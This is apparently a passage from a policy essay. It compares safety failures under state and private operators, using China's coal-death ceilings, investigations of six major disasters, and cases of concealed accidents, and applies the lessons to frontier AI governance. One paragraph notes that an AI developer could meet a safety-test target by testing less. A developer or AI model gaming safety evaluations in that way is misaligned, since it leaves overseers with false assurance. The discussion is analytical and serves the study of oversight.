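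Provinces then divided their ceilings among cities. Some also adopted the "no safety, no promotion" rules that seem to have had the most effect at politically connected companies. Guangdong adopted them first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial governments had them by June 2015.

Each year's ceiling depended heavily on the deaths reported the year before. By Fisman and Wang's estimates, a province that reported 10 per cent fewer deaths could expect a ceiling 5 or 6 per cent lower the next year. This kept up the pressure on officials but also gave them a reason not to beat the target by too much.

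The results looked excellent. Reported deaths in all categories together fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012.

### The break at the ceiling

Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio of one or less meant the province had met its target. Officials can make mines and roads safer, but they can't control the exact number of deaths. Without manipulation, about as many provinces should therefore finish the year just above the ceiling as just below it. Instead, the ratios clustered at or just below one, and far fewer were just above it. This drop was statistically significant in every category, including coal.

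The timing of the break in the figures strengthens the case. In most categories, it was absent at the end of September and appeared only in the last quarter, when officials knew how many more deaths their ceiling allowed. Coal showed some sign of a break by September, when many provinces were already close to their limit for the year, but the break at the final ceiling was sharper.

Officials could meet their targets without hiding any deaths. A road death counted only if the victim died within seven days of the accident, so officials in a province near its limit had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. The rules for workplaces were also vague enough that in 2007 the regulator had to issue a note explaining that deaths at unlicensed firms counted as workplace deaths, and the note had no legal force. This could have mattered a good deal in coal, where a mine might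 keep operating after losing its licence. In the interview, Fisman says that he and Wang claim only that officials found some way to "fudge the numbers", not that deaths went unreported.

The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to reclassify or conceal. This is to be expected if officials were manipulating the figures, but hard to explain if they were working harder on safety towards the end of the year.

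The local promotion rules fit the same pattern. They were associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points, from 19 per cent, in a province's chance of exceeding a ceiling, although the estimate is only weakly significant. Among provinces that stayed within their ceilings, results were almost the same with and without the rules, so the rules seem mainly to have moved provinces from just above a ceiling to just below it.

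Fisman and Wang also tested whether provinces sacrificed safety for growth. Provinces that did better against their economic targets were less likely to exceed their death ceilings. Perhaps competent governments achieve both growth and safety. But provincial officials also influence the growth figures, so some provinces may have been better only at producing the numbers that Beijing wanted.

The ceilings may still have saved lives. Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out a real improvement, because officials might have cut deaths substantially and then adjusted the last few in the count. The coal figures give some support to that view. The average province ended the year at 82 per cent of its coal ceiling, compared with 94 per cent of its overall ceiling. Most coal provinces were therefore not only just under the limit. A last-minute adjustment can't account for a result 18 per cent below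 the ceiling, although under-reporting throughout the year could.

### Could officials have hidden the whole fall?

Wright answers that safety almost certainly improved remarkably, even if officials hid some deaths. For every 100 deaths recorded in the early 2000s, 5 were recorded in 2020. If officials recorded every death in the earlier period, they would have had to hide 95 out of 100 in 2020 for the true number to have stayed the same. If they were already hiding half of all deaths, the true number was 200, and they would have had to hide 195 out of 200 in 2020.

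More realistic assumptions still leave a large improvement. If officials recorded every death in the early 2000s but hid four out of five in 2020, the true number would have fallen by three-quarters. Because output more than doubled, deaths per ton would have fallen by well over 80 per cent.

Hiding 19 deaths out of 20 would also mean silencing thousands of families. The figures Fisman and Wang collected add up to nearly 26,000 reported coal-mining deaths between 2005 and 2012, so local authorities were clearly recording many deaths.

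The long gap between the largest disasters is also good evidence of real improvement, because so many deaths are hard to hide. An explosion at the Sunjiawan mine killed 214 people in 2005, according to CECC's *Work Safety Administration Finds Negligence and Faulty Equipment Caused Deadly Mine Disaster* (2005), a notice from a US congressional commission on China. When another explosion killed at least 82 people in May 2026, Global News' *Authorities investigate after China coal mine explosion kills at least 82* (2026) called it China's worst coal mine disaster in more than 16 years.

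Small accidents are much easier to hide than large ones. In October 2026 a court in Shanxi, in northern China, jailed 41 people over mining accidents that killed 54 workers between 2006 and 2022. Xinhua's *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026) reports 48 accidents, so most killed a single person. The convictions included bribery and failure to report accidents. Such concealment makes the official death rate too low, but it would have to become far more common over time to produce a 95 per cent fall in that rate.

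The official level of deaths is therefore less trustworthy than the trend. Fisman and Wang calculate that the official figures for 2005 imply a workplace death rate of 1.8 per 100,000 people in China, virtually the same as in the United States. That is very hard to believe of a country that was so much poorer and had such dangerous mines.

Checking the figures has also become harder. The detailed data Wright relies on end in 2009, and journalists who might have exposed hidden accidents have since come under tighter control. The regulator stopped publishing provincial death counts and ceilings at the end of 2011, although the ceilings remained in force. It gave Fisman and Wang some of the missing numbers on request, but told them it had not collected any for the third quarter of 2012 because of the Communist Party's national congress. The case for a real improvement is therefore strongest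 up to about 2010. For later years it rests more on the size of the fall and the rarity of very large disasters.

### What recent accidents reveal

The 2026 explosion happened on 22 May at Liushenyu, a privately controlled mine in Shanxi. China Daily's *SPP to oversee handling of Shanxi mine explosion case* (2026) reported that 247 people were underground, of whom 82 had died and two were missing. A notice board at the entrance listed 124 people as underground.

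The most detailed account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, reprinted in 凤凰网's *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026). The mine had two monitoring systems and two sets of drawings, one to show inspectors and one that matched the real tunnels. Workers dug coal at hidden faces behind doors made of wire mesh and woven sacks, sprayed with concrete to look like rock. When inspectors arrived, someone at the entrance warned those inside, who shut the door and smeared it with coal dust. Many of the miners worked for outside contractors, whom the mine paid by the ton or by the metre of tunnel.

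Hidden coal faces distort both the death count and the output figure used to calculate the official death rate. Their coal is not counted in the mine's output, and an owner who conceals a face has reason to conceal deaths there too. Hidden faces also let a mine dig more than its permit allows and avoid tax. Private and smaller mines are the most common offenders, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), and regulators have shut 510 hidden operations since 2023.

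This supports the view that private owners take more risks when ignoring a hazard speeds up production. But Liushenyu was a product of Shanxi's 2009 merger programme, with permission to produce 1.2 million tons a year, and not one of the primitive village pits that the government had set out to close. Consolidation may have improved the mine's machines but provided no incentive for its owner to obey the rules.

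The national regulator had listed the mine in 2024 as having severe natural hazards, and in 2025 the mine was fined over a hidden coal face. Officials had penalised it at least five times in five years and had stationed safety supervisors there. In January 2026 the province still put it in the second of four safety classes. The fines were evidently negligible compared with the profit from unrecorded coal.

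*In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reports that investigators were examining the county's party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion. By 19 July, six people from the Shanxi bureau of the national mine-safety regulator were also under investigation, according to *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查，此前山西特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故致82人死亡* (吴, 2026). The suspicions are unproven, but if they are right, keeping the inspectorate outside the local government's control did not stop some of its staff from protecting a dangerous mine.

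Government-owned mines have had fatal accidents too. In March 2024 a gas explosion killed nine people at Xieqiao, which belongs to a large state-owned energy group in Anhui province. The official inquiry by 国家矿山安全监察局安徽局, *安徽省淮河能源控股集团有限责任公司谢桥煤矿“3·11”较大瓦斯爆炸事故调查报告* (2024), attributed the explosion to poor gas control and failure to remove ignition sources while miners worked through a geological fault. In December 2025 water from old workings flooded the Datonggou mine in the north-east and killed five people. The miners had kept digging after the first signs of water. 孙 (2026), in *黑龙江鸡西大通沟煤矿“12·21”较大水害事故调查报告发布*, reports that the people recommended for punishment included staff of a city's state-assets office, which suggests that a local government had a stake in the mine.

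Open-cast mining is safer on average than underground mining, but a slope collapse at an open-cast mine in Inner Mongolia killed 53 people in February 2023. 淮南市应急管理局's *内蒙古阿拉善新井煤业有限公司露天煤矿“2·22”特别重大坍塌事故* (2024), a summary that a city safety bureau circulated as a warning, says that the company had illegally given the work to an unqualified contractor and cut the slopes too high and steep, and that supervision by the authorities was lax.

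Four accidents are too few to show which owners are safer, particularly without figures for how much coal each group produced. The Liushenyu explosion killed more people than the other three accidents combined, so it would almost entirely determine any ranking by deaths.

Cheating has continued since Liushenyu became a national scandal. On 5 December 2026, 京报网's *蒙蔽瓦斯探头 编造虚假报告 矿山致命隐患根源何在？* (2026), a state television report on mines in Guizhou province, described covered gas sensors and fabricated safety reports. Faulty gas monitoring had also contributed to the accident at Sunjiawan 21 years earlier.

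To get better information, Shanxi issued rules in June 2026 on rewards for people who report serious hazards or violations at mines. The rules, 山西省应急管理厅's *山西省矿山安全生产举报奖励实施细则* (2026), specifically encourage mine employees and the families of dead miners to come forward. Caixin reports that one county offered up to 2 million yuan, about $295,000, for exposing a hidden coal face. A reward that large suggests that officials don't expect ordinary inspections to find hidden faces.

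### When pressure from the top works

Wright attributes part of the long improvement in safety to China's growing wealth, changes in the labour market and a more financially sound coal industry. Miners with other job offers can refuse the most dangerous work, and a profitable mine can afford new equipment. But he considers the state's commitment and policies central to at least the speed and scale of the change. This is an argument about state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The Chinese state had tolerated very dangerous mines for years while it put growth first. Once its leaders decided that deaths had to fall, it could close mines, force mergers and threaten officials' careers across the country.

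Every province received ceilings at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. Wright's judgement is still plausible, because deaths fell so sharply while production was rising.

Coal mining suited this kind of campaign. Fatal accidents were frequent enough for Beijing to set yearly limits on deaths and notice when a province exceeded them. Engineers already knew how to prevent most of these deaths, with better ventilation, gas drainage and roof supports. The leadership also wanted to reduce them because mining disasters had become a public embarrassment. Deaths from miners' lung disease were harder to count and prevent, because the disease kills slowly and often after a miner has left the job. The limits covered only accidents, so an official could meet every target without reducing the dust in the mines.

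A yearly ceiling on deaths also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a county has one mine with a 1 per cent chance each year of an explosion that kills 80 people. The expected toll is 0.8 deaths a year, but the mine adds nothing to the county's figures in 99 years out of 100. An official who stays for five years has a 95 per cent chance of leaving before an explosion happens. The ceiling therefore gives that official much more reason to prevent the roof falls that kill one or two miners every year than to prevent an explosion.

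The most serious dangers of frontier AI resemble the explosion more than the roof falls. The coal campaign suggests that China's leaders could quickly reduce a frequent and visible harm from AI if they decided to, even though private companies develop most of the models. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to set targets for something other than the harm itself, such as dangerous results in safety tests, and a developer could meet such a target by testing less.

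## What investigations of major accidents found

Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so evidence about how one might happen has to come from disasters in other technologies. Official investigations are the best source because investigators can question the people involved and read the messages they sent before the accident.

Three of the most thoroughly investigated accidents happened in state programmes: the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Three others happened under private operators: the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout in 2010, the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

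Several of these accidents are mixed cases. Private contractors built the shuttle and did much of the work to prepare it for flight. Boeing employees did part of the government's certification work on the 737 MAX. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, belonged to investors but had close to a monopoly in its region, so competition can't explain much of what happened there.

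### How the six failures happened

At Chernobyl, the staff of reactor 4 were testing a source of emergency power for use if the plant lost its outside supply. The grid controller in Kiev had asked them to keep generating electricity, so they held the reactor at half power for about nine hours. Its power then dropped too far, while xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. To keep the reaction going, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods. They started the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700.

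This was so dangerous, the IAEA's safety advisers explain, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. In this type of reactor, extra boiling could therefore speed up the reaction, which caused more boiling. Lowering the rods should have stopped the reaction. But a length of graphite hung below each rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed the water aside and briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. The advisers think the attempt to shut down the reactor may well have been decisive in the accident, though they doubt anyone will know for certain.

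The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas leaked through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. The joint relied on rubber seals called O-rings, which respond more slowly in the cold. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing from the inside. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

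The Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for BP. The rig belonged to Transocean, and Halliburton supplied the cement. On 20 April 2010 the cement failed to hold back the oil and gas. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem, and the emergency valves on the sea floor did not seal the well. Oil Change International's *A failure of management* reports that 11 workers died and over four million barrels of oil spilled.

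On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant. A tsunami far higher than the sea defences then flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

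| Accident | What failed | Who had warned | Pressure | Who inspected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl (state) | Unstable reactor, faulty rods, improvised test | Staff at another plant, three years earlier | Electricity output | Weak state regulator | New rods, richer fuel, minimum power level |
| Challenger (state, with contractors) | Seals in a booster joint | Contractor's engineers, the night before | 24 flights a year by 1990 | Safety staff under the managers they checked | New joint, new safety office, less reliance on the shuttle |
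| Columbia (state, with contractors) | Wing broken by foam | Engineers who asked for pictures of the wing | Fixed date for a space station flight | Safety offices funded by the programmes they checked | Tank changes, inspection of the shuttle in orbit |
| Deepwater Horizon (private) | Cement, misread test, emergency valves | Cement contractor's model and laboratory tests | Well late and over budget | Agency that also collected oil revenue | Government split the agency |
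| Fukushima (private, near-monopoly) | Low sea defences, flooded generators | TEPCO's own engineers, three years earlier | Cost of new defences and of a shutdown | Agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | New regulator, state control of TEPCO |
| Boeing 737 MAX (private) | Software that relied on one sensor | Boeing engineer, test pilot and factory manager | Race with Airbus, promise of little pilot training | Federal agency, partly through Boeing staff | Second sensor, simulator training, new law |

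### Warnings that did not stop the work

Somebody had warned of the danger, or found evidence of it, before each of the six accidents. Challenger is the best documented case. On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and one reportedly said he was "appalled" by it.

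Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers repeated their objections. One of four managers asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the four made the final decision on their own. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, to please a major customer. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known of them.

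In this case private engineers argued for caution, a government customer pushed for speed, and private managers gave way. The case doesn't fit well as an example of either state recklessness or a contractor cutting corners.

During Columbia's flight, NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the damaged wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the news site Spaceflight Now. Managers had decided that foam was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. According to a case study NASA wrote for its own staff (NASA, 2011), the engineers who studied the foam strike should have become a "Tiger Team" under standing procedures, which would have given them clearly defined responsibilities. They worked instead as a "Debris Assessment Team", which had no such status,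 and the board found that they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission.

The warning before Chernobyl was shared more widely but led to less action. After staff at the Ignalina plant found the rod fault in 1983, the reactor's chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised design changes, which he never made. His organisation also said it would forbid operators to withdraw the rods completely, but never did. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

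The private companies handled warnings in similar ways. Halliburton's computer model predicted that the Macondo well would need 21 centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP used six. A BP engineer wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story", which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quoted at the start of its chapter on the blowout. More centralisers might not have prevented the blowout, but Halliburton's laboratory results were a clearer warning because they suggested that the cement mixture was unstable.

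In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for about 6. Senior managers knew this but asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that TEPCO and the authorities could have prevented it.

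A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In an earlier simulator session, a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired, and considered the result catastrophic. In 2018 a manager at the factory warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged Boeing to pause production, though he was concerned about the general quality of the aircraft, not MCAS. The US House transport committee described these events in its 2020 report on the crashes.

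A warning can fail because it never reaches the people who could act on it, as happened with NASA's launch director, or because they hear it and decide to carry on, as TEPCO's managers did. Better reporting channels would help only in the first case.

### Deadlines

NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised routine and economical flights, and those promises depended on flying often. In 1985 it published a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990. Its nine flights that year already strained its staff and equipment, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. Some contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that commitments to customers created pressure to launch a certain number of flights on time.

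Seventeen years later, NASA was working towards a deadline of 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was due to carry an important section to the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing the support of the White House and Congress. To meet the deadline, it had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the workforce.

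Boeing also had a countdown clock, in a conference room of the 737 MAX programme. It was trying to catch up with Airbus, which had started selling a more efficient rival. Boeing had told airlines that pilots of the older 737 would need no simulator training to fly the MAX, and had promised Southwest $1 million off each aircraft if they did. The MCAS software could have made that training necessary, so Boeing had a reason to play it down to regulators and pilots.

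The Macondo well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. The commission found that many of the risky decisions saved the companies time and money, but it did not establish that anyone had deliberately traded safety for either. At Fukushima, the pressure came from the cost of new defences and the fear that regulators or courts might close the plant until the defences were built.

The Soviet case is harder to judge because the IAEA's advisers had no internal messages like those American investigators obtained from NASA and Boeing. The grid's demand for electricity did delay the test.

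A Soviet commission reported in 1991 that planners had compared three reactor designs for Chernobyl, and that the one eventually built ranked last on engineering and economic grounds. The responsible ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the lowest-ranked design in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. Although they had no competitors, Soviet planners did have a target for new generating capacity.

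### Inspectors who depended on the inspected

None of the six operators had a regulator that was both independent and strong. The Soviet state had approved Chernobyl's reactor type even though the design did not meet many of the country's own requirements.

NASA largely inspected itself. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, but one spent only a quarter of his time on shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. Nobody invited a safety representative to the call with Thiokol. After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

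A rule that a manager can waive on his own offers little protection. In July 1985 the manager of the booster project imposed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to the seals. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and the leaders of the shuttle programme did not know it existed.

The American offshore regulator both policed drilling and collected the government's income from it, and these two jobs conflicted. Its rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread. Process Engineering's *US final report* (2011) notes that the commission blamed government bodies as well as the companies.

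The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the 737 MAX, was a separate agency with a long record of improving safety, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Some of them knew about the test pilot's slow response and did not tell the agency. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first. A formally independent inspector can still rely on the company for most of its information. AI regulators would face the same difficulty if they relied on developers' own test results.

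### What changed, and what came back

Engineers usually fixed the part that had failed. Soviet officials told the IAEA that engineers had fitted new control rods to the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a fast system meant to act within 2.5 seconds. The engineers also used richer fuel and extra neutron absorbers to make the reaction more stable, and set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation.

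Changing the organisation was much harder. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes a redesigned booster, new procedures and changes in personnel after Challenger. A new head of safety reported directly to NASA's administrator, as the commission had recommended. But the safety offices at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's auditor pointed this out in 1990, and reviews in 1999 and 2002 also found that NASA's safety staff lacked real independence. Spaceflight Now reported that the Columbia board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

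Meanwhile, a 1996 contract had given one private company, United Space Alliance, responsibility for much of the shuttle's operation and safety checking. NASA cut its compulsory inspection points by more than half and lost experienced engineers. The board thought this made an already weak safety system weaker and more complicated. This fits Hart and colleagues' prediction that contracting out can lower quality in ways that are hard to specify. However, the main damage seems to have been to NASA's ability to check the work, and the board did not find that the company had cheated.

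The aviation journalist Graham Warwick counted 29 recommendations in the Columbia report, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank and narrowly missed Discovery's wing. According to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, by the following spring NASA was again under pressure to finish the space station and had delivered another redesigned tank before completing its safety tests. The shuttles nevertheless flew until 2011 without another fatal accident.

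Boeing also had safety problems again. The company changed MCAS to use two sensors, airlines gave pilots simulator training, and Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification in 2020. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

### Which causes depend on the owner

The same problems recur under both kinds of owner: deadlines, disregarded warnings, weak inspection and the habit of treating past luck as proof of safety. Before Challenger, damage to the booster seals had appeared on more than half of the flights since the tenth, and managers took each safe landing as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Foam or other debris had hit the shuttle on every flight before Columbia's last. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of damage the "normalization of deviance". TEPCO's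 managers reasoned similarly about a tsunami that had not happened in living memory.

Responsibility was divided in state programmes as well as private ones, and having a single government in charge doesn't guarantee that its departments communicate. Three companies shared the work at Macondo, and the Oil Spill Commission attributed the blowout to management failure at all three. It said that better management "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout" (McCoy, 2011, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*). In the Soviet Union, one ministry was responsible for designing Chernobyl's reactor and another for running it, and the plant's operators did not understand the hazards that the designers knew about.

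Commercial rivalry was an important cause only at Boeing. The contrast with state programmes is partial, though, because NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising that the programme would pay for itself, which meant attracting nearly all of the world's launch business.

Ownership had a clearer effect on the consequences of the accidents. BP paid tens of billions of dollars, and the Japanese government took control of TEPCO in 2012. NASA suffered long delays and public criticism, but it could not go bankrupt. The prospect of ruin still did not make the companies careful enough. BP could pay for enormous harm, so it was not judgment-proof in the usual sense. Its engineers took risks because they did not expect the well to blow out, and a larger penalty has little effect on people who do not expect to pay it.

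The quality of the investigation depended more on the country than on whether the owner was public or private. American investigators published testimony and internal messages about both a government agency and private companies. The IAEA's advisers at first accepted the Soviet account that blamed Chernobyl's operators, and only six years later shifted the emphasis to the design of the control rods and safety systems. The Soviet commission of 1991 reviewed psychological studies of Chernobyl's staff and found that the staff were no better or worse than those at other nuclear plants, which makes unusual recklessness an unlikely explanation.

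The plant's former deputy chief engineer criticised even the revised version, arguing in Nuclear Engineering International that it repeated a false assumption about boiling at the bottom of the core. He had a personal interest, since investigators had blamed him and his staff, but his objection shows that the physical cause was still disputed years later.

### What a handful of accidents can show

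Because we chose three accidents from each kind of programme, the equal numbers don't show that the two are equally safe. A fair comparison would need to include every accident and every year of operation, and even then it would probably be inconclusive.

Suppose state-run plants had one severe accident in 10,000 operating years and private plants had two in the same number. Accidents are partly a matter of chance, so each count may differ from the number expected from the plants' true level of danger. After one accident, the 95 per cent range for the expected number is about 0.03 to 5.6. After two, it is about 0.24 to 7.2. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the private plants might be several times as dangerous as the state plants or several times safer.

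If three accidents happen, the chance that exactly two are at private plants is 37.5 per cent when the two groups are equally safe and 44 per cent when the private plants are twice as dangerous. These chances are so close that someone who was undecided before seeing the record should be almost as undecided afterwards.

Researchers would need about 70 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a twofold difference. At the rates in this example, that would take roughly 450,000 operating years, or about a thousand years with the world's approximately 440 working power reactors.

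A few accidents can still refute an extreme claim. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, reported that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA lost two in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The record is consistent with a risk of roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight, a range that includes Feynman's own estimate of about 1 in 100.

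One accident is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. Challenger and Columbia show that a state programme with no domestic rival can still put its schedule ahead of safety, and Fukushima shows that a private company facing little competition can do the same. These accidents don't show how often this happens.

### Programmes that did not fail

Studying only failures can also mislead investigators about causes. Suppose that 90 of 100 dangerous programmes have tight deadlines, and that a tenth of those with tight deadlines and a tenth of those without have a disaster. Nine of the ten programmes that fail will have had tight deadlines. An investigator who looks only at those ten may conclude that tight deadlines cause disasters, although in this example they make no difference.

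Hindsight distorts the evidence about warnings in the same way. The shuttle had more than 2.5 million parts, and engineers must have worried about many that never failed. After a disaster, investigators look for the warning that came true. To find out whether ignoring warnings is dangerous, they would also need to know how often organisations ignore them without an accident.

The remedy is to compare failures with similar programmes that avoided them. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and met a tsunami about 13 metres high. It shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. The decision about how high to build explains why only Onagawa survived. Ownership and inspection do not, since both plants belonged to investor-owned utilities with regional near-monopolies and had the same regulator.

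The Columbia board made a similar comparison with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Like NASA, the programme was part of the government, but the people who set its technical requirements did not answer to the managers responsible for costs and schedules. Its leaders also asked for minority opinions, and if there were none, they examined the decision more carefully. Its director served for at least eight years, long enough to have to deal with the results of a bad decision.

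The Navy's record is impressive but is weaker evidence than it seems. If its reactors had the 0.03 per cent yearly chance of an accident that Dubin and Rothwell assumed for a civilian reactor, the Navy would still have had a 19 per cent chance of having no accidents. The board also chose the Navy because it was successful, which creates the opposite bias to studying only failures. The Navy learned some of its caution from disaster, beginning a strict programme to prevent flooding two months after it lost the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963.

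Rocket launches fail often enough to allow a more informative comparison. The US Air Force pays the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, to check each launch independently, from the first design requirements to the analysis of the flight. The corporation has no stake in the schedule or the cost. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9 per cent of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. Private companies built the rockets in both groups, so the gap may be due more to the independent checks than to who built the rockets. Commercial customers may also have used newer or cheaper designs, which could explain some of the gap.

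## How accidents and near misses are reported or hidden

The Aerospace Corporation can check a rocket only if its builders share their data. Governments and companies have often withheld information about accidents and near misses from people who could have used it.

An organisation can report an accident or near miss to its own leaders, a ministry or a regulator without telling the public. It can also tell others who run the same equipment and may face the same fault. In theory, a government that censors the press could still run a safe industry, as long as its officials hear about every fault and warn every plant that needs to know.

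### Secrets kept by governments

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plant in the Urals that made plutonium for bombs. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste had heated up and dried out, leaving explosive salts. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away over the next two years, mostly without explaining why.

The Soviet government did not confirm the accident until 1989. The CIA had heard about it by around 1960 but did not tell the public either. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, mentioned the explosion in a magazine article, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then pieced together evidence from Soviet research papers that described contaminated fish and plants but omitted the source of the radiation.

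Managers at Mayak knew what had caused the tank explosion and could change their own tanks, but engineers abroad could not learn from it. The United States also stored large amounts of liquid waste from plutonium production, yet in the early 1980s scientists at its national laboratories still disagreed about whether a tank at Mayak had exploded. Mayak's managers also did not become careful with all their waste. In the late 1960s, after a drought, wind spread radioactive dust from a lake that the plant used as a dump.

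Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Like Mayak, it belonged to the state and made plutonium for bombs. The British government announced the fire and banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. William Penney, who ran Britain's nuclear weapons research, led an inquiry that took only a few weeks. It found poor instruments, weak organisation and no proper manual for the operation that had gone wrong.

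Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, feared that the full report would discourage the US Congress from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. He published a summary that put more of the blame on the staff's judgement, and the full report came out only in 1988, under the 30-year rule for releasing government papers. But officials had read it and acted much sooner. They permanently closed both of Windscale's reactors of this type, and a 1959 law introduced licensing and inspection for civil reactors. Secrecy mostly harmed the staff, who were blamed for decades, and outside scientists, who could not check the official account.

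In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Admitting the leak would have exposed a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty to give up. The KGB seized hospital records, but two pathologists kept tissue samples showing that the victims had breathed in the spores. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

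Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat anthrax patients without knowing the source of the infection. Doctors elsewhere waited more than a decade for evidence that people can fall ill six weeks after inhaling anthrax, which affects how long exposed people need antibiotics. The cause of the leak is still uncertain. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who later moved to the United States, had heard that a worker removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing.

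Britain and the Soviet Union were both protecting weapons programmes, so these cases are better evidence about military secrecy than about state ownership in general. The British public learned of the Windscale fire within days, while the Soviet public waited decades for the truth about Mayak. Newspapers, farmers and an elected opposition would have made a complete cover-up very difficult in Britain.

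### What TEPCO hid

Private companies have also kept dangerous faults secret. In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced that TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had falsified inspection records at its reactors. The regulator identified 29 suspected cases from the late 1980s and the 1990s, many of which involved cracks in the steel structures around reactor cores.

The regulator had known of the allegations for two years. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for the American company General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government in 2000. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, which was likely to discourage others from reporting problems. After the scandal became public, TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

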